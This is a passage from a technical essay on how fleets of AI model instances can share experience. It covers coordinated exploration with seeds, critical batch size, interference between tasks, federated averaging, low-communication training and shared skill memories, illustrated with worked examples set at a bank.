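with a separate seed for each corridor, and then acts as if its guesses were true. If the pooled average is 0 and the uncertainty is 10, an agent with a seed of 1 expects a prize of 10, while an agent with a seed of −0.5 expects −5. They therefore choose different corridors. Because an agent keeps its seeds, it doesn't change its mind without new evidence. Once shared observations have moved the average to 3 and cut the uncertainty to 1, the two guesses become 4 and 2.5, so the agents come to agree as they learn.

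In the corridor problem, 100 agents with seeds did as well on average as 100,000 optimistic ones, but the problem was designed to expose the weakness of identical choices. In a more complex problem, 10,000 agents looked for the best ten-step route through a network of 100 points. The optimistic agents lost 49.9% more reward, relative to the best route, than the agents with seeds. Agents that drew new random guesses at every step lost 191% more, because they kept abandoning their plans.

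Dimakopoulou, Osband and Van Roy (2018), in *Scalable Coordinated Exploration in Concurrent Reinforcement Learning*, extended the method to neural networks and taught groups of agents to swing up and balance a pole. Again, groups that used seeds learned quickly with far fewer agents than the alternatives needed. But *Causal Coordinated Concurrent Reinforcement Learning* (2024) points out that seed sampling assumes every agent faces an identical problem, which is rarely true of agents with different customers.

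### What it costs to assign different experience

Agents need almost no communication to get their seeds, since each can draw its own. In the neural-network version, however, every agent adds its own random noise to the shared data and trains its own network on the result. A thousand agents then need a thousand rounds of training instead of one, and they no longer have identical weights.

With language models, an easier way to increase diversity is to change the instructions. Zhang, Yu and colleagues reported in *Verbalized Sampling* (2025) that asking a model for several answers with their probabilities made its creative writing 1.6 to 2.1 times as diverse as when it was asked directly for one answer.

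Random choices still overlap, so if a thousand instances each pick one of a thousand procedures to test, they will try only about 632 on average. To cover all thousand, the instances have to claim procedures from a shared list, which adds to contention cost. Someone also has to write the list and work out which procedures are really different. At a bank, some of the harm from testing falls on the customers who get the worse procedures.

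Whether the effort is worthwhile depends on how much the collective gains from more varied information. Suppose that assigning different work to a thousand instances halves r from 0.01 to 0.005. The effective sample size rises from 91 to 167. Adding more instances at the old r could never have raised it that far. But if 1% more independent data raises productivity by 0.1%, each instance becomes only about 6% more productive, so a scheme that took up a tenth of the instances' working time would leave the bank worse off.

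## How fast parallel experience can be turned into learning

Even when a thousand instances bring back entirely different experience, a training program can't turn all of it into skill at once, because each update should start from the weights that the last one produced. A gradient gives the slope of the loss only at the current weights. Pooling the experience of a thousand instances can make the estimate of that slope very precise, but the program still has to update the weights before it can estimate the next slope.

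What instances can experience depends on what they have already learned. Suppose a bank's instances have to learn to find the right form and then to fill it in. Until they can find the form, their records will contain nothing about filling it in, even with ten times as many instances.

### Signal and noise in one update

Parallel experience does make each step better. The slope from a single example is a noisy estimate of the slope for the whole job, and averaging B independent examples divides the variance of that noise by B. McCandlish, Kaplan and Amodei (2018), in *An Empirical Model of Large-Batch Training*, compare the noise with the signal. In its simple form, their gradient noise scale is

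noise scale = variance of the slopes between examples / (true slope)²

with both quantities summed over all the weights. For a model with one weight, a true slope of 2 and a variance of 400, the noise scale is 100. An average over 100 examples then has a variance of 4, which equals the square of the slope.

The noise scale determines how much progress an update can make. Suppose the program moves a single weight by s times the estimated slope, and the loss near the current weight is a parabola with curvature h. The loss then falls on average by

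s × slope² − ½ × h × s² × (slope² + variance/B)

The first term is the gain from moving downhill. The second is the cost of overshooting, which noise increases. Choosing the best s gives

progress per update = greatest possible progress / (1 + noise scale/B)

With a noise scale of 100, a batch of 10 examples achieves 9% of the greatest possible progress, a batch of 100 achieves 50%, and a batch of 1,000 achieves 91%, so adding more examples can gain at most the remaining 9%.

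### Trading updates for data

If each update makes half the greatest possible progress, training needs twice as many of them. Over a whole training run,

updates = minimum updates × (1 + B_crit/B)

The amount of data is the number of updates times B, so

data = minimum data × (1 + B/B_crit)

B_crit is the critical batch size, which McCandlish and colleagues define as the minimum data divided by the minimum number of updates. In their theory it is roughly the noise scale, averaged over training.

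| Batch size | Updates (multiple of minimum) | Data (multiple of minimum) |
|---|---|---|
| One-tenth of critical | 11 | 1.1 |
| Critical | 2 | 2 |
| Ten times critical | 1.1 | 11 |
| A hundred times critical | 1.01 | 101 |

Suppose a model needs at least 1,000 updates and at least a million examples, so its critical batch size is 1,000. At that size, training takes 2,000 updates and two million examples. Increasing the batch size to 10,000 cuts the updates to 1,100 but raises the examples to 11 million.

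If a collective puts all its new experience into each update, adding 1% more instances speeds up learning by almost 1% when the batch is small, by 0.5% at the critical batch size, and by 0.09% at ten times that size.

McCandlish and colleagues tested the theory on tasks from recognising digits to playing video games. The noise scale predicted the critical batch size to within about a factor of ten, across tasks where that size ranged from 20 to over ten million. The highest figure, for five-a-side matches in Dota 2, is a lower bound based on the batch size OpenAI's team used, because a full comparison would have cost too much. The critical size also typically grew tenfold or more during training, as the slope flattened while the noise remained. A collective that is too large to train a model efficiently at first may therefore be the right size later.

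### A fleet a hundred times larger

Zhang, Morwani and colleagues (2024), in *How Does Critical Batch Size Scale in Pre-training?*, trained language models with 85 million to 1.2 billion weights on web text. They defined the critical batch size as the size at which training needs 20% more data than with small batches, rather than twice as much, as in McCandlish's definition. On the curve above, their critical size is one-fifth of McCandlish's.

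When the model and its training data grew together, the critical size rose as the 0.47 power of model size. Zhang and colleagues then varied one at a time. With the amount of data fixed, the exponent for model size fell to 0.087, while giving a 302-million-weight model more data raised the critical size much as before. Their fit for that model was

critical batch size in tokens = 22.91 × (training tokens)^0.47

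This gives about 1.1 million tokens for a training run of ten billion tokens and about ten million for a run of a trillion, though a trillion-token run is far larger than any measured.

If a fleet grows a hundredfold and collects a hundred times the data in the same period, the critical batch size grows only about 8.7 times (100^0.47). Training then needs about 11.5 times as many updates to process the data efficiently. If each update takes as long as before, training takes about 11.5 times as long, even though collecting the data took no longer.

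The company could keep the number of updates the same and make every batch a hundred times larger. If the old fleet's batches were at Zhang's threshold, the 0.47 power and the trade-off curve together imply that the hundredfold data would teach the model about as much as 21 times the old data would in batches of efficient size. With a scaling exponent of 0.1, reducible error would fall by 26%, instead of the 37% expected if all the data were used in batches of efficient size. Even an infinitely large fleet would match only about 29 times the old data, because learning from more data also raises the minimum number of updates needed.

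### Revisions since 2025

The growth of critical batch size with data looks fairly secure. *Power Lines* (Bergsma, Dey and colleagues, 2025) used a different text collection, network design and training schedule, and found an exponent of 0.46 in smaller runs and about 0.5 across all runs. At 0.5, a fleet 100 times as large would have a critical batch size ten times as large. *Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks* applied the formula to runs of one billion to 152 billion tokens, and its batches stayed at least 20% below the critical size that Zhang's fit predicts.

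The noise scale has proved less reliable for predicting the limit. Merrill, Arora and colleagues (2025), in *Critical Batch Size Revisited*, object that the theory assumes plain gradient descent and equal curvature in every direction, neither of which holds for language models. They measured the limit directly by training copies of a partly trained model on two billion more tokens, each with a different batch size, and finding the largest batch that did not noticeably worsen the loss. For models of one billion and seven billion weights, the limit started near zero, rose quickly during training and levelled off at around 4,096 documents, or 17 million tokens. The noise scale was too low by several orders of magnitude, so a company that relied on it could badly underestimate how many instances it can use.

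Merrill and colleagues then trained a model, doubling the batch size twice as the limit rose. It needed 43% fewer updates than a model trained with small batches throughout, and ended with slightly lower loss. A company could likewise add instances to the pool as its model improves.

*How to Set the Batch Size for Large-Scale Pre-training?* (2026) questions the trade-off itself. Many developers now hold the learning rate constant for most of training and lower it only at the end. During the constant phase, the loss curves for different batch sizes crossed, and from then on the larger batches needed less data to reach a given loss. This result is inconsistent with the usual formula.

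### Language models that learn by reinforcement

*When Do Larger Batches Help Scale LLM Reinforcement Learning?* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) measured the limit for a language model that learns from its own attempts. A model with 30 billion weights practised maths problems, producing eight answers to each and learning from which were correct. The table shows what it took to reach about 77% on competition problems.

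| Answers per update | Updates | Total answers | Hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,024 | 120 | 122,880 | 11.9 |
| 2,048 | 60 | 122,880 | 9.5 |
| 4,096 | 30 | 122,880 | 8.8 |
| 8,192 | 15 | 122,880 | 8.4 |
| 16,384 | 12 | 196,608 | 14.7 |
| 32,768 | 6 | 196,608 | 14.0 |

Up to a batch size of 8,192 answers, each doubling halved the number of updates the model needed without increasing the total number of answers. Beyond that size, the model needed 1.6 times as many answers. These totals are approximate because Li and colleagues tested the model only at intervals.

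The largest batches took more hours because Li and colleagues used the same chips throughout, so more answers took longer to produce. That doesn't carry over to a deployed fleet. A bank's instances generate experience as a by-product of serving customers, so the number of updates may matter more to the bank than the total number of answers. The number of updates keeps falling all the way to the last row of the table.

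The gains also required retuning the learning rate, which Li and colleagues raised in proportion to the square root of the batch size. When they doubled the batch from 1,024 to 2,048 answers without changing the learning rate, the model needed 67% more answers. With a different learning method and model, the efficient range of batch sizes ended between 2,048 and 4,096 answers.

Longer tasks need larger batches, because a single reward at the end gives little information about which of many actions produced it. In *To Critic Or Not To Critic*, Wei, Pu and colleagues (2026) found that lengthening attempts from 5 actions to 200 raised the noise scale from 13 attempts to 533 for a simulated pendulum, and from 144 to 4,032 for a simulated running robot. Not all learning methods follow the theory. *Value-Based Deep RL Scales Predictably* (2025) found little relationship between the noise scale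 and the best batch size for agents that learn to predict the future reward of each action.

### From batch size to number of instances

To convert a batch size into a fleet size, a company can divide it by what each instance contributes between updates:

instances = batch size / attempts per instance between updates

Suppose a bank's requests are about as noisy as Li's maths problems, so the largest efficient batch is 8,192 attempts. Suppose also that each instance takes 100 minutes per request, and that requests are independent and each goes into exactly one update. With an update every five hours, as at Cursor, each instance contributes three attempts, so about 2,700 instances fill the batch. With daily updates, about 570 are enough. If the bank could update every ten minutes, it could use about 82,000 instances.

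The limit therefore depends as much on the speed of the training system as on the work. It also depends on whether experience is counted in tokens or attempts. An instance that writes 40 tokens a second produces 720,000 tokens in five hours, so 14 instances would fill a batch of ten million tokens in that time. But that batch size comes from training on text, where the model learns to predict every token. In reinforcement learning, there may be only one reward for thousands of tokens, so counting attempts is a better guide.

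If instances' experience overlaps, adding more instances may never reduce the noise enough. With a noise scale of 8,000 attempts and a correlation of 0.001 between attempts, progress per update is at most about 11% of the maximum, no matter how many instances there are.

Task length also limits how quickly updates can follow one another. If each attempt takes a week and every update waits for fresh attempts, 15 updates take 15 weeks. If Li's figures applied to such tasks, a fleet making 1,024 attempts a week would need 120 weeks to reach the same level, while one making 32,768 would need six. A company can shorten the wait by overlapping the rounds. In Wei's experiments with agents that use the command line, the training program accepted attempts from versions of the model up to four updates old.

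### What a fleet can do with surplus experience

A million instances at the bank would make three million attempts every five hours, about 370 times the efficient batch. The instances beyond the 2,700 needed to fill that batch may still be useful for learning.

The bank can store the surplus and use it in later updates. By the formula, a batch ten times the critical size achieves 91% of the greatest progress possible in one update. If the program splits it into ten batches and makes ten updates, each achieves 50% of that maximum, for a total about 5.5 times as large. This takes more training time but no more experience. Storage works well for text, which doesn't change while the model trains. Stored attempts lose value as the model improves, because they show the mistakes of an older version.

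The bank can also select the most useful attempts. In Li's experiment, the model learned nothing from problems it always or never solved, so the training program filtered them out and favoured problems the model solved about half the time. A larger fleet gives the bank more of these problems to choose from.

Surplus data can support a larger model, which may eventually reach a lower error. But Bergsma and colleagues calculate that training is faster with a smaller model and more data, because each update takes less time and the extra data raises the critical batch size. The reverse is true if chips can process a large model as quickly as a small one, because a larger model reaches a given loss in fewer updates.

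Large fleets have their clearest advantage where the signal is weak. If the noise scale is 4,000 attempts, an update based on 40 attempts makes only 1% of the most progress an update could make, and McCandlish and colleagues describe such updates as "mostly noise". A small collective can still learn by making many of these updates or by saving up attempts, but this takes longer, a serious handicap when lessons go out of date quickly. Cursor, which learns from its users' noisy reactions, relies on large batches.

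Better learning methods can narrow this advantage. Wei and colleagues tested a critic, a second network that estimates how well an attempt is going before it ends, so the model doesn't have to learn from the final reward alone. On command-line tasks, a model trained with a critic on 128 attempts per update did as well as one trained without a critic on 512, and training it took about a quarter of the computing. At 2,048 attempts per update, the critic no longer helped.

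### Learning sooner and learning more

The critical batch size concerns how soon a model reaches a given level of performance, and is little guide to the best level it can reach. In Khatri and colleagues' experiments, larger batches raised that ceiling but slowed progress at first, as Wei and colleagues note. In Merrill and colleagues' text experiment, a fixed large batch took 75% fewer updates than small batches, and its loss after a final stage of training was only 0.002 higher.

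A short trial could therefore mislead a company trying to measure g. The company might train one model on the experience of 1,000 instances and another on the experience of 10,000. If both pools supply more than the efficient batch, the two models may look almost equally good after a week. The larger pool's rare cases may start to matter only after the model has learned the common ones, so the company would have to keep training both models until they stopped improving.

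## When lessons from different tasks interfere

Experience from one kind of work can make an instance worse at another. Suppose a bank's mortgage instances learn to collect every document before they act, because incomplete applications fail. If the instances that block stolen cards pick up the same habit, thieves have more time to use the cards. Researchers call this negative transfer. *A Survey on Negative Transfer* (Zhang, Deng and colleagues, 2020) defines it as a loss of performance in one domain from using data or knowledge from another. *Characterizing and Avoiding Negative Transfer* (2018) relates it to the learning algorithm, the difference between the domains and the data available from the target domain. Whether experience from one job helps or harms performance in another may therefore depend on the training method.

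Negative transfer has at least three causes. Two tasks may require opposite changes to the same weights (gradient conflict). Copies that train separately may diverge so much that their average suits none of them (client drift). Training on a new task may also cause catastrophic forgetting of an older skill. Better training methods can reduce all three, but they can't help when the right answer differs between instances.

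### When to pool and when to learn alone

Suppose each of the bank's instances serves one branch, and the bank wants to know how many days each branch's customers take to return a form. Customers' return times have a variance v of 100, or a standard deviation of ten days. The branches' true averages vary much less, with a variance h of 1. Each instance has records of n customers.

An instance that uses only its own records has an expected squared error of v/n. If it uses the average of all N instances' records instead,

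error with full pooling = h × (1 − 1/N) + v/(nN)

The part with h reflects how far a branch differs from the average branch, and the part with v is the noise left after averaging. Full pooling is better if this total is below v/n. Subtracting v/(nN) from both sides leaves the factor (1 − 1/N) on each, so it cancels, and the rule is

h < v/n

With these variances, full pooling stops helping once each instance has 100 records of its own, whether the bank runs ten instances or a million. Extra instances make the pooled average more precise but don't reduce the differences between branches.

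An instance can do better than either by combining its own average with the pooled one:

estimate = w × own average + (1 − w) × pooled average, with w = h / (h + v/n)

Under partial pooling, an instance with ten records gives its own average a weight of 9%, and one with 1,000 records gives it 91%. The table shows the expected squared error with 1,000 instances.

| Records per instance | Learning alone | Full pooling | Partial pooling |
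|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10.00 | 1.01 | 0.92 |
| 100 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.50 |
| 1,000 | 0.10 | 1.00 | 0.09 |

Partial pooling has the lowest error in every row, but it improves only slightly on learning alone once an instance has many records. The gain from a larger collective also levels off. When each instance has ten records, the error of partial pooling falls from 1.82 with ten instances to 1.00 with 100, but only to 0.92 with 1,000.

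These results assume that the bank knows both variances. If it estimated h at 0.01 when the true value was 1, an instance with 1,000 records would rely far too much on the pool, and its error would be about 0.83, eight times its error without the pool.

Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2021) proved a similar rule for a broad class of models in *A Theorem of the Alternative for Personalized Federated Learning*. Federated averaging gives the best possible guarantee when the clients' ideal models differ by less than a threshold proportional to 1/n, and training alone does when they differ by more. They suggest trying both and keeping whichever has the lower test error. Their result ignores constant factors, so it doesn't rule out a gain from partial pooling, which in the bank example can at most halve the error of the better of the two methods. The proof also requires a loss with a single lowest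 point, which neural networks generally don't have.

### Client drift and conflicting gradients

Early experiments on federated learning showed that accuracy can fall sharply when clients hold different kinds of data. *Federated Learning with Non-IID Data* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2018) divided examples from ten classes among ten clients. When each client had a random mix, averaging their networks worked almost as well as training on all the data in one place. When each had only one class, accuracy fell by up to 11 percentage points on handwritten digits, 51 on small photographs and 55 on spoken keywords. With two classes per client, the largest losses were about 2, 16 and 15 points, respectively.

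The tasks were compatible, since one network can learn all ten classes, but the clients' networks had drifted apart between rounds of averaging. Giving every client a shared sample covering all ten classes, equal to 5% of the data, raised accuracy on the photographs by about 30%.

*SCAFFOLD* (Karimireddy, Kale and colleagues, 2019) analysed this drift and proposed a correction. Suppose a model has a single weight w, and its loss is w² on one instance's job and 3(w − 8)² on another's. If each instance trains until it reaches its own best weight, 0 or 8, the average is 4 and the total loss is 64. The best shared weight is 6, where the total loss is 48, because an error of the same size adds three times as much loss on the second job.

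In SCAFFOLD, each instance keeps an estimate of the slope on its own job. At every local step, it subtracts this estimate from the current slope and adds the average of all the instances' estimates. At a weight of 6, the two slopes are 12 and −12 and their average is zero, so the corrected steps are also zero and both instances stay there. Each instance has to store its correction between rounds and send it with its model update, which doubles the traffic. A weight of 6 is still only the best compromise, so an instance whose job needs a weight of 0 may do better alone.

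Gradients from different tasks can conflict even when all the data is in one place. Yu, Kumar and colleagues (2020), in *Gradient Surgery for Multi-Task Learning*, call two gradients conflicting if they point more than 90 degrees apart. They argue that conflict alone does no harm, because the average gradient is still the right direction for the tasks taken together. Conflict becomes harmful when one gradient is also much larger than the other and the loss curves sharply. An update then tends to help the dominant task less than expected and hurt the other task more than expected.

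Yu and colleagues' remedy removes the part of each task's change that opposes the other's. Suppose mortgage cases call for changing two weights by (4, 0), and fraud cases call for (−1, 1). The sum is (3, 1). Its effect on each task is its dot product with the change that task calls for. For fraud, this is −1 × 3 + 1 × 1 = −2, so fraud detection gets worse. After the correction, the mortgage change is (2, 2) and the fraud change is (0, 1). Their sum, (2, 3), improves both, with an effect of 8 on mortgages and 1 on fraud. Yu and colleagues reported gains of more than 30 percentage points in reinforcement learning on several tasks.

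Later tests cast doubt on how much such methods add. *In Defense of the Unitary Scalarization for Deep Multi-Task Learning* (Kurin, De Palma and colleagues, 2022) reports that adding up the tasks' losses worked as well as these methods or better when combined with standard techniques from single-task training. The more complex methods usually need a separate gradient for each task, which takes memory and time. According to *Do Current Multi-Task Optimization Methods in Deep Learning Even Help?* (2022), giving each task a well-chosen weight also matches the complex methods, although searching for those weights systematically takes a prohibitive amount of computing.

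### Language models that learn several tasks

Interference has become a practical problem again because developers now use reinforcement learning to train one language model for many kinds of work. Cai, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Advancing General-Purpose Reasoning Models with Modular Gradient Surgery*, trained models with 7 and 8 billion weights on maths and open-ended chat. When the smaller model, Qwen, was trained on chat and then maths, its chat score dropped sharply. When it was trained on maths and then chat, it still scored 9.6 points lower on chat than a chat-only model. The maths training had made its answers less varied, which left it less able to explore. Mixing both tasks in every update didn't solve the problem. Even with 90% maths, the model was worse at maths than one trained only on maths.

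Cai and colleagues then removed conflicts between gradients separately in each part of the network. This raised the average score over plain mixing by 4.3 points for Llama, the larger model, and by 4.5 for Qwen, from 40.4 to 44.9. The older method, which corrects the whole gradient at once, reached 44.2 on Qwen, so it accounts for most of the gain. Rescaling each task's training signal reached only 41.9, which suggests that balancing the tasks better could not replace the correction in this case.

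Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *SFT Conflicts, RL Coexists*, found much less interference with reinforcement learning. They trained a model with 1.5 billion weights on several reasoning tasks, one after another, and tested it on maths, science, logic and code. Reinforcement learning raised accuracy by an average of 24.9% relative to the starting model. Supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to reproduce given answers, lowered it by 23.1%, mostly because accuracy on logic fell from 31% to 9%. Reinforcement learning changed the weights far less, and its changes for different tasks were almost at right angles, so training on one task barely disturbed the others. On average, reinforcement learning on one task raised accuracy on that task by 6.8 points and on the other three by 2.3.

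The choice of tasks may explain why the two studies disagree. Problems in maths, science, logic and code have answers that a program can check, and they all reward careful reasoning. A good chat reply often needs a different style from a good solution to a maths problem. If so, a company can safely pool reinforcement learning across jobs that reward similar behaviour, but not across all its jobs.

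Companies can also train copies separately and merge them. *Predicting and Repairing Merge Collapse in Large Language Models* (2026) explains that averaging copies fine-tuned for different tasks cancels part of what each has learned. It introduces a score for this interference that can be calculated before merging, and the score correctly predicted 12 of 14 outcomes. *Learning Not To Interfere* (2026) shows that interference isn't inevitable. Researchers adjusted five specialist models before merging them, and the best merged models scored 102.9 and 104.6 on average, on a scale where 100 is the specialists' own performance.

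### Pooling data from different robots

Robots are a harder test because instances with different bodies need different movements for the same task. For *Open X-Embodiment* (2023), O'Neill, Rehman and colleagues gathered over a million recordings from 22 types of robot and trained models on data from nine of them. They aligned the robots' commands only roughly, so the same command could produce very different movements.

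"Open X-Embodiment" first compared RT-1, a network with 35 million weights trained on one robot's data, with RT-1-X, the same network trained on the pooled data. Pooling raised the average success rate by 50% across five small datasets. On a Google robot with a large dataset of its own, pooling lowered the success rate from 92% to 73%. The pooling rule predicts this pattern, because robots with little data of their own have the most to gain.

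RT-2-X, a model with 55 billion weights, avoided most of the loss and reached 91% on the Google robot. O'Neill and colleagues conclude that pooling can help even robots with plenty of data if the model is large enough. But RT-2-X clearly beat the single-robot RT-1 in only one of three tests with large datasets and roughly matched it in the other two. RT-2-X was also far larger than RT-1 and had learned from web data, so these tests don't isolate the effect of pooling.

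Pooling had a much clearer effect on new skills. On tasks that appeared only in another robot's data, the Google robot succeeded 27.3% of the time with a large model trained on the Google robot's data and 75.8% with RT-2-X, which was trained on pooled data. When RT-2-X was trained without the other robot's data, the success rate was 42.8%, so that data accounted for about two-thirds of the gain. Pooling made no real difference with unfamiliar objects and surroundings.

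Later researchers have tried to make different robots' records more comparable, which in effect lowers h. *Unify Robot Actions in Camera Frame* (2025) reports that mixing raw data from different robots can cause negative transfer, while describing every movement from the camera's point of view keeps performance strong. *LAP* (2026) argues that a common format for actions isn't enough. It presents a model trained to describe movements in ordinary language and claims the first strong transfer to new types of robot without further training. But the review *Toward Unified Robot Learning* (2026) reports that transfer remains difficult between very different machines, such as a simple gripper and a hand with fingers.

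### The price of keeping tasks apart

A company can also avoid interference by sharing less, for example by giving each job its own adapter, a small set of extra weights on top of a shared model. The shared weights can still learn from every job, so this resembles partial pooling. But adapters don't automatically protect old skills. Zhu and colleagues used them in all their training, and supervised fine-tuning still destroyed most of the model's skill at logic. The company also has to choose the right adapter for each request and retest them all whenever it updates the shared weights.

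Several developers instead train specialists separately and then teach one model to imitate them all. The *Solar Open 2 Technical Report* (2026) describes twelve specialists, for work ranging from maths to safety. The final model answers a prompt, a routing rule picks the specialist for that kind of prompt, and the model adjusts its probabilities for each token towards the specialist's. Only one specialist runs on each answer, so adding specialists doesn't increase the computing per answer. But twelve models with 250 billion weights each don't fit on the chips together, so the training program keeps swapping them in and out.

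This works best if the specialists haven't diverged too far. *Strong Starts, Simple Recipes* (2026) describes five specialists that can be merged before this teaching begins because they all come from the same base model. *Branch and Consolidate* (2026) warns that a specialist's guidance is harder to use where the specialist and the final model favour different next tokens. This supports Hanson's doubts about recombining copies that have adapted to different jobs. The specialists can't benefit from each other's lessons until the company combines them. A company that updates its model every few hours, as Cursor does, would have to repeat this work in every cycle or delay combining the lessons.

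Clustering, or pooling lessons only among instances with similar tasks, can reduce error considerably if the groups are well chosen. Suppose the bank's thousand branches, with ten records each, fall into ten types of 100 branches, and 80% of the variance between branches is between types. Full pooling within each type then cuts the squared error from 1.01 to 0.30. Groups can also be too small. With a hundred groups of ten, the error would be at least 1 even if all the branches in a group were identical, because each group would have too few records to average out the noise.

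Instances in smaller pools also miss lessons that would have helped everyone. If the learning elasticity g is 0.1 and all lessons are equally useful to all instances, dividing the pool into ten makes each instance about 21% less productive. Clustering is worthwhile only if interference would have reduced productivity by more than dividing the pool and sorting the instances do together.

Sorting branches by type is hardest when they have few records, which is also when pooling helps most. With ten records, a branch's own average is typically off by about three days, while the types differ by only about one day, so the bank can't tell from the records which type a branch belongs to. With 1,000 records it often could, but the branch would hardly need the pool. The bank would have to use other information, such as whether a branch is in a city, and keep it up to date. If that information were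 useless and the groups were effectively random, the error would rise to 1.09, slightly worse than with a single pool.

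## Sharing through weights and sharing through memory

A company can pass pooled lessons to its instances by updating their weights or by storing the lessons in a shared external memory. The same experience can produce different gains through each channel, so the learning elasticity g depends partly on which channel the company uses.

### From local experience to new weights

McMahan and colleagues' 2017 paper introduced federated averaging, the standard method of federated learning. A server sends the current weights to a group of instances. Each instance trains on its own records for a while and returns its new weights, but keeps the records. The server then averages the results, counting each instance in proportion to its number of records n:

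new weight = (n₁ × w₁ + n₂ × w₂ + …) / (n₁ + n₂ + …)

If an instance with 300 records moves a weight to 0.40 and one with 100 records moves it to 0.60, the new weight is 0.45.

This method suits hospitals or phone owners who don't want to hand over their data. A bank that owns all its instances can avoid client drift by collecting the records in one place and training one copy, as Cursor does. Either way, the updated model is then tested and released.

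Distillation combines models' behavior instead of their weights, for example by training one model to imitate several specialists. Teacher and pupil can therefore differ in size and design. The teacher can also be the same model with extra information in its context window. In *Sample-Efficient Learning from Agent Experience* (2026), a model that can see its past attempts reconsiders its action at each step, and a copy that can't see them learns to make the same choices. On software tasks and text-adventure games, this method clearly outperformed training directly on the records of those attempts. It also matched standard reinforcement learning with at least 9.6 times fewer samples from the environment. That reduction would be useful to a bank whose samples come from real customers.

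Companies can also merge adapters. A common type of adapter stores the change to a large table of weights as the product of two thin tables. For a table with 10,000 rows and 10,000 columns, an adapter of rank 16 needs 320,000 numbers (2 × 16 × 10,000) instead of 100 million.

Averaging the thin tables separately can produce the wrong change. Suppose each table holds a single number. One instance's numbers are 1 and 1, and another's are −1 and −1. Both products are 1, so the two instances learned the same change. But the averaged numbers are both 0, so their product is 0. Averaging the products gives the correct change, but the average of a thousand different rank-16 changes may no longer fit in a small adapter. The company then has to add it to the base weights, or compress it and lose some detail.

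### How much traffic weight sharing needs

A model with a trillion weights at two bytes each takes up 2 terabytes. Sending it over a 100-gigabit-per-second link takes 160 seconds. If a thousand machines each sent their full weights to one server through that one link, the server would need about 44 hours to receive them.

Ring all-reduce avoids this bottleneck. The machines form a ring, and each divides its update into N pieces. A machine passes a piece to its neighbour, which adds its own version of that piece and passes on the sum. After N − 1 steps, every machine holds one finished piece, and another N − 1 steps carry the finished pieces round to everyone. Each piece is 1/N of the model, so

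traffic per machine = 2 × (N − 1)/N × model size

This comes to 3.6 terabytes with ten machines and just under 4 terabytes with a thousand or a million, which takes about 320 seconds to send. The transfer time therefore hardly grows with the size of the collective.

Delay and failures do grow with the number of machines. If every step adds a fixed delay of one millisecond, a ring of a thousand machines adds about two seconds of delay per round, and a ring of a million adds about 33 minutes. Arranging the machines in a tree shortens the delay. A simple ring also stops when any machine fails. If each machine has a 1 in 10,000 chance of failing during a round, a ring of 1,000 fails in about 10% of rounds and a ring of 10,000 in about 63%.

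Central training needs much less traffic from the instances. An instance that writes 40 tokens a second for five hours produces about 3 megabytes of text, roughly 1/700,000 the size of the model's weights. The new weights must still be sent to each machine, but only once, and one machine or group of machines can use them to serve many instances.

### Synchronising rarely

Training programs can also reduce traffic by letting copies learn alone for longer. In DiLoCo (distributed low-communication training), several replicas of a model train separately for a fixed number of steps. As *Communication-Efficient Language Model Training Scales Reliably and Robustly* (2025) explains, the program then averages the changes in their weights and uses the average to update a shared model. This update usually includes momentum, which carries forward part of the earlier changes. If a training step takes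 10 seconds and synchronisation takes 320 seconds, synchronising every 500 steps instead of every step reduces synchronisation's share of the total time from 97% to about 6%.

DiLoCo with up to eight replicas matched ordinary parallel training at predicting web text, according to *What happens when nanochat meets DiLoCo?* (2025). Later versions cut communication by a factor of up to 500, on models of up to 10 billion weights. Researchers have mostly compared how well the models predict text. They know less about how well the models do particular tasks after fine-tuning.

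*Distributed and Decentralised Training* (2025) reports that these methods still work when some replicas drop out or train on different kinds of data, and that they improve with model size. By contrast, Zhao and colleagues found large losses in federated learning, but their worst case gave each client only one class of example, while two large samples of text usually have much more in common.

Work in 2026 has concentrated on unreliable and unequal machines. *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (2026) deals with training that withstands failures, and *HeLoCo* (2026) deals with replicas that have different hardware and data and don't all synchronise at once. A thousand instances each training their own replica would still be far more than the eight replicas in the comparison above. A company could more safely use a few training clusters, each learning from the records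 of many instances.

### From an episode to a shared lesson

Sharing through memory starts with a record of what happened. *SkillClaw* (Ma, Yang and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that improves a shared set of skills, which are written procedures an agent can load for a task. The system records each user's request, every action and tool result, and the final reply. The reply alone isn't enough because it usually doesn't show, for example, that the agent called two tools in the wrong order.

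SkillClaw groups all users' sessions by the skill they used, and a language model then analyzes each group to find possible improvements. If a skill works for one user and fails for another, comparing the two sessions can show which part needs to change. The model can rewrite the skill, create a new one or make no changes.

To merge lessons, a system must first recognise when two of them are about the same thing. *CoMIC* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) translates descriptions of a step into a standard form, so that an instruction to stack the red block on the blue one becomes "stack(red, blue)". In *Experience Makes Skillful* (2026), a medical agent edits an existing skill when a new one overlaps with it. Merging can hide how much evidence a lesson has, so the system in *How Much Should an Agent Remember?* (2026) counts how many times agents reached each lesson independently.

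When a new task arrives, a search program picks a few entries and puts them in the instance's context window. The entries can vary in detail. *A Comprehensive Survey of Agent Distillation across Models, Artifacts, and Harnesses* (2026) describes a memory that passes a strong model's experience to a smaller one as whole workflows, examples of subtasks, and instructions for calling particular tools. An agent having trouble with one tool can read a short example instead of a whole workflow. *How Much Should an Agent Remember?* found that weak models must be given less to read.

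A lesson of 50 tokens takes up about 200 bytes, so traffic is negligible and the main cost is reading. Suppose each of the bank's thousand instances handles 14 requests a day and reads 1,000 tokens of lessons for each. At $8 per million tokens, this costs $112 a day. If training the same lessons into the weights costs $50,000 and makes the reading unnecessary, the training pays for itself in about 15 months, or in about 11 hours with a million instances. Larger collectives therefore have more reason to use the weights, because the cost of training is spread over more instances while each instance's reading cost stays the same.

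### Tests of shared memory

In *Experience Scaling*, Yin and colleagues also tested whether shared lessons help with new questions. They gave Llama 3 a store built from 80% of the questions in a school biology set and tested it on the other 20%. Condensed lessons raised accuracy by 4.6% compared with no store and by 3% compared with raw records. These are small differences on a fifth of the questions in one subject. Gains were larger on repeated questions, so part of the improvement probably came from remembering the answers.

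SkillClaw's main test had eight simulated users and lasted six days. The agents ran on Qwen3-Max and worked on realistic tasks, such as summarising messages or searching for papers. Each night the system proposed changes to the skills, ran the old and new versions on tasks from that day, and kept a change only if the new version did better. The table shows scores for the four kinds of task that Ma and colleagues report.

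| Kind of task | Day 1 | Day 6 | When the score rose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Social interaction | 54.0% | 60.3% | Day 2, after a skill changed |
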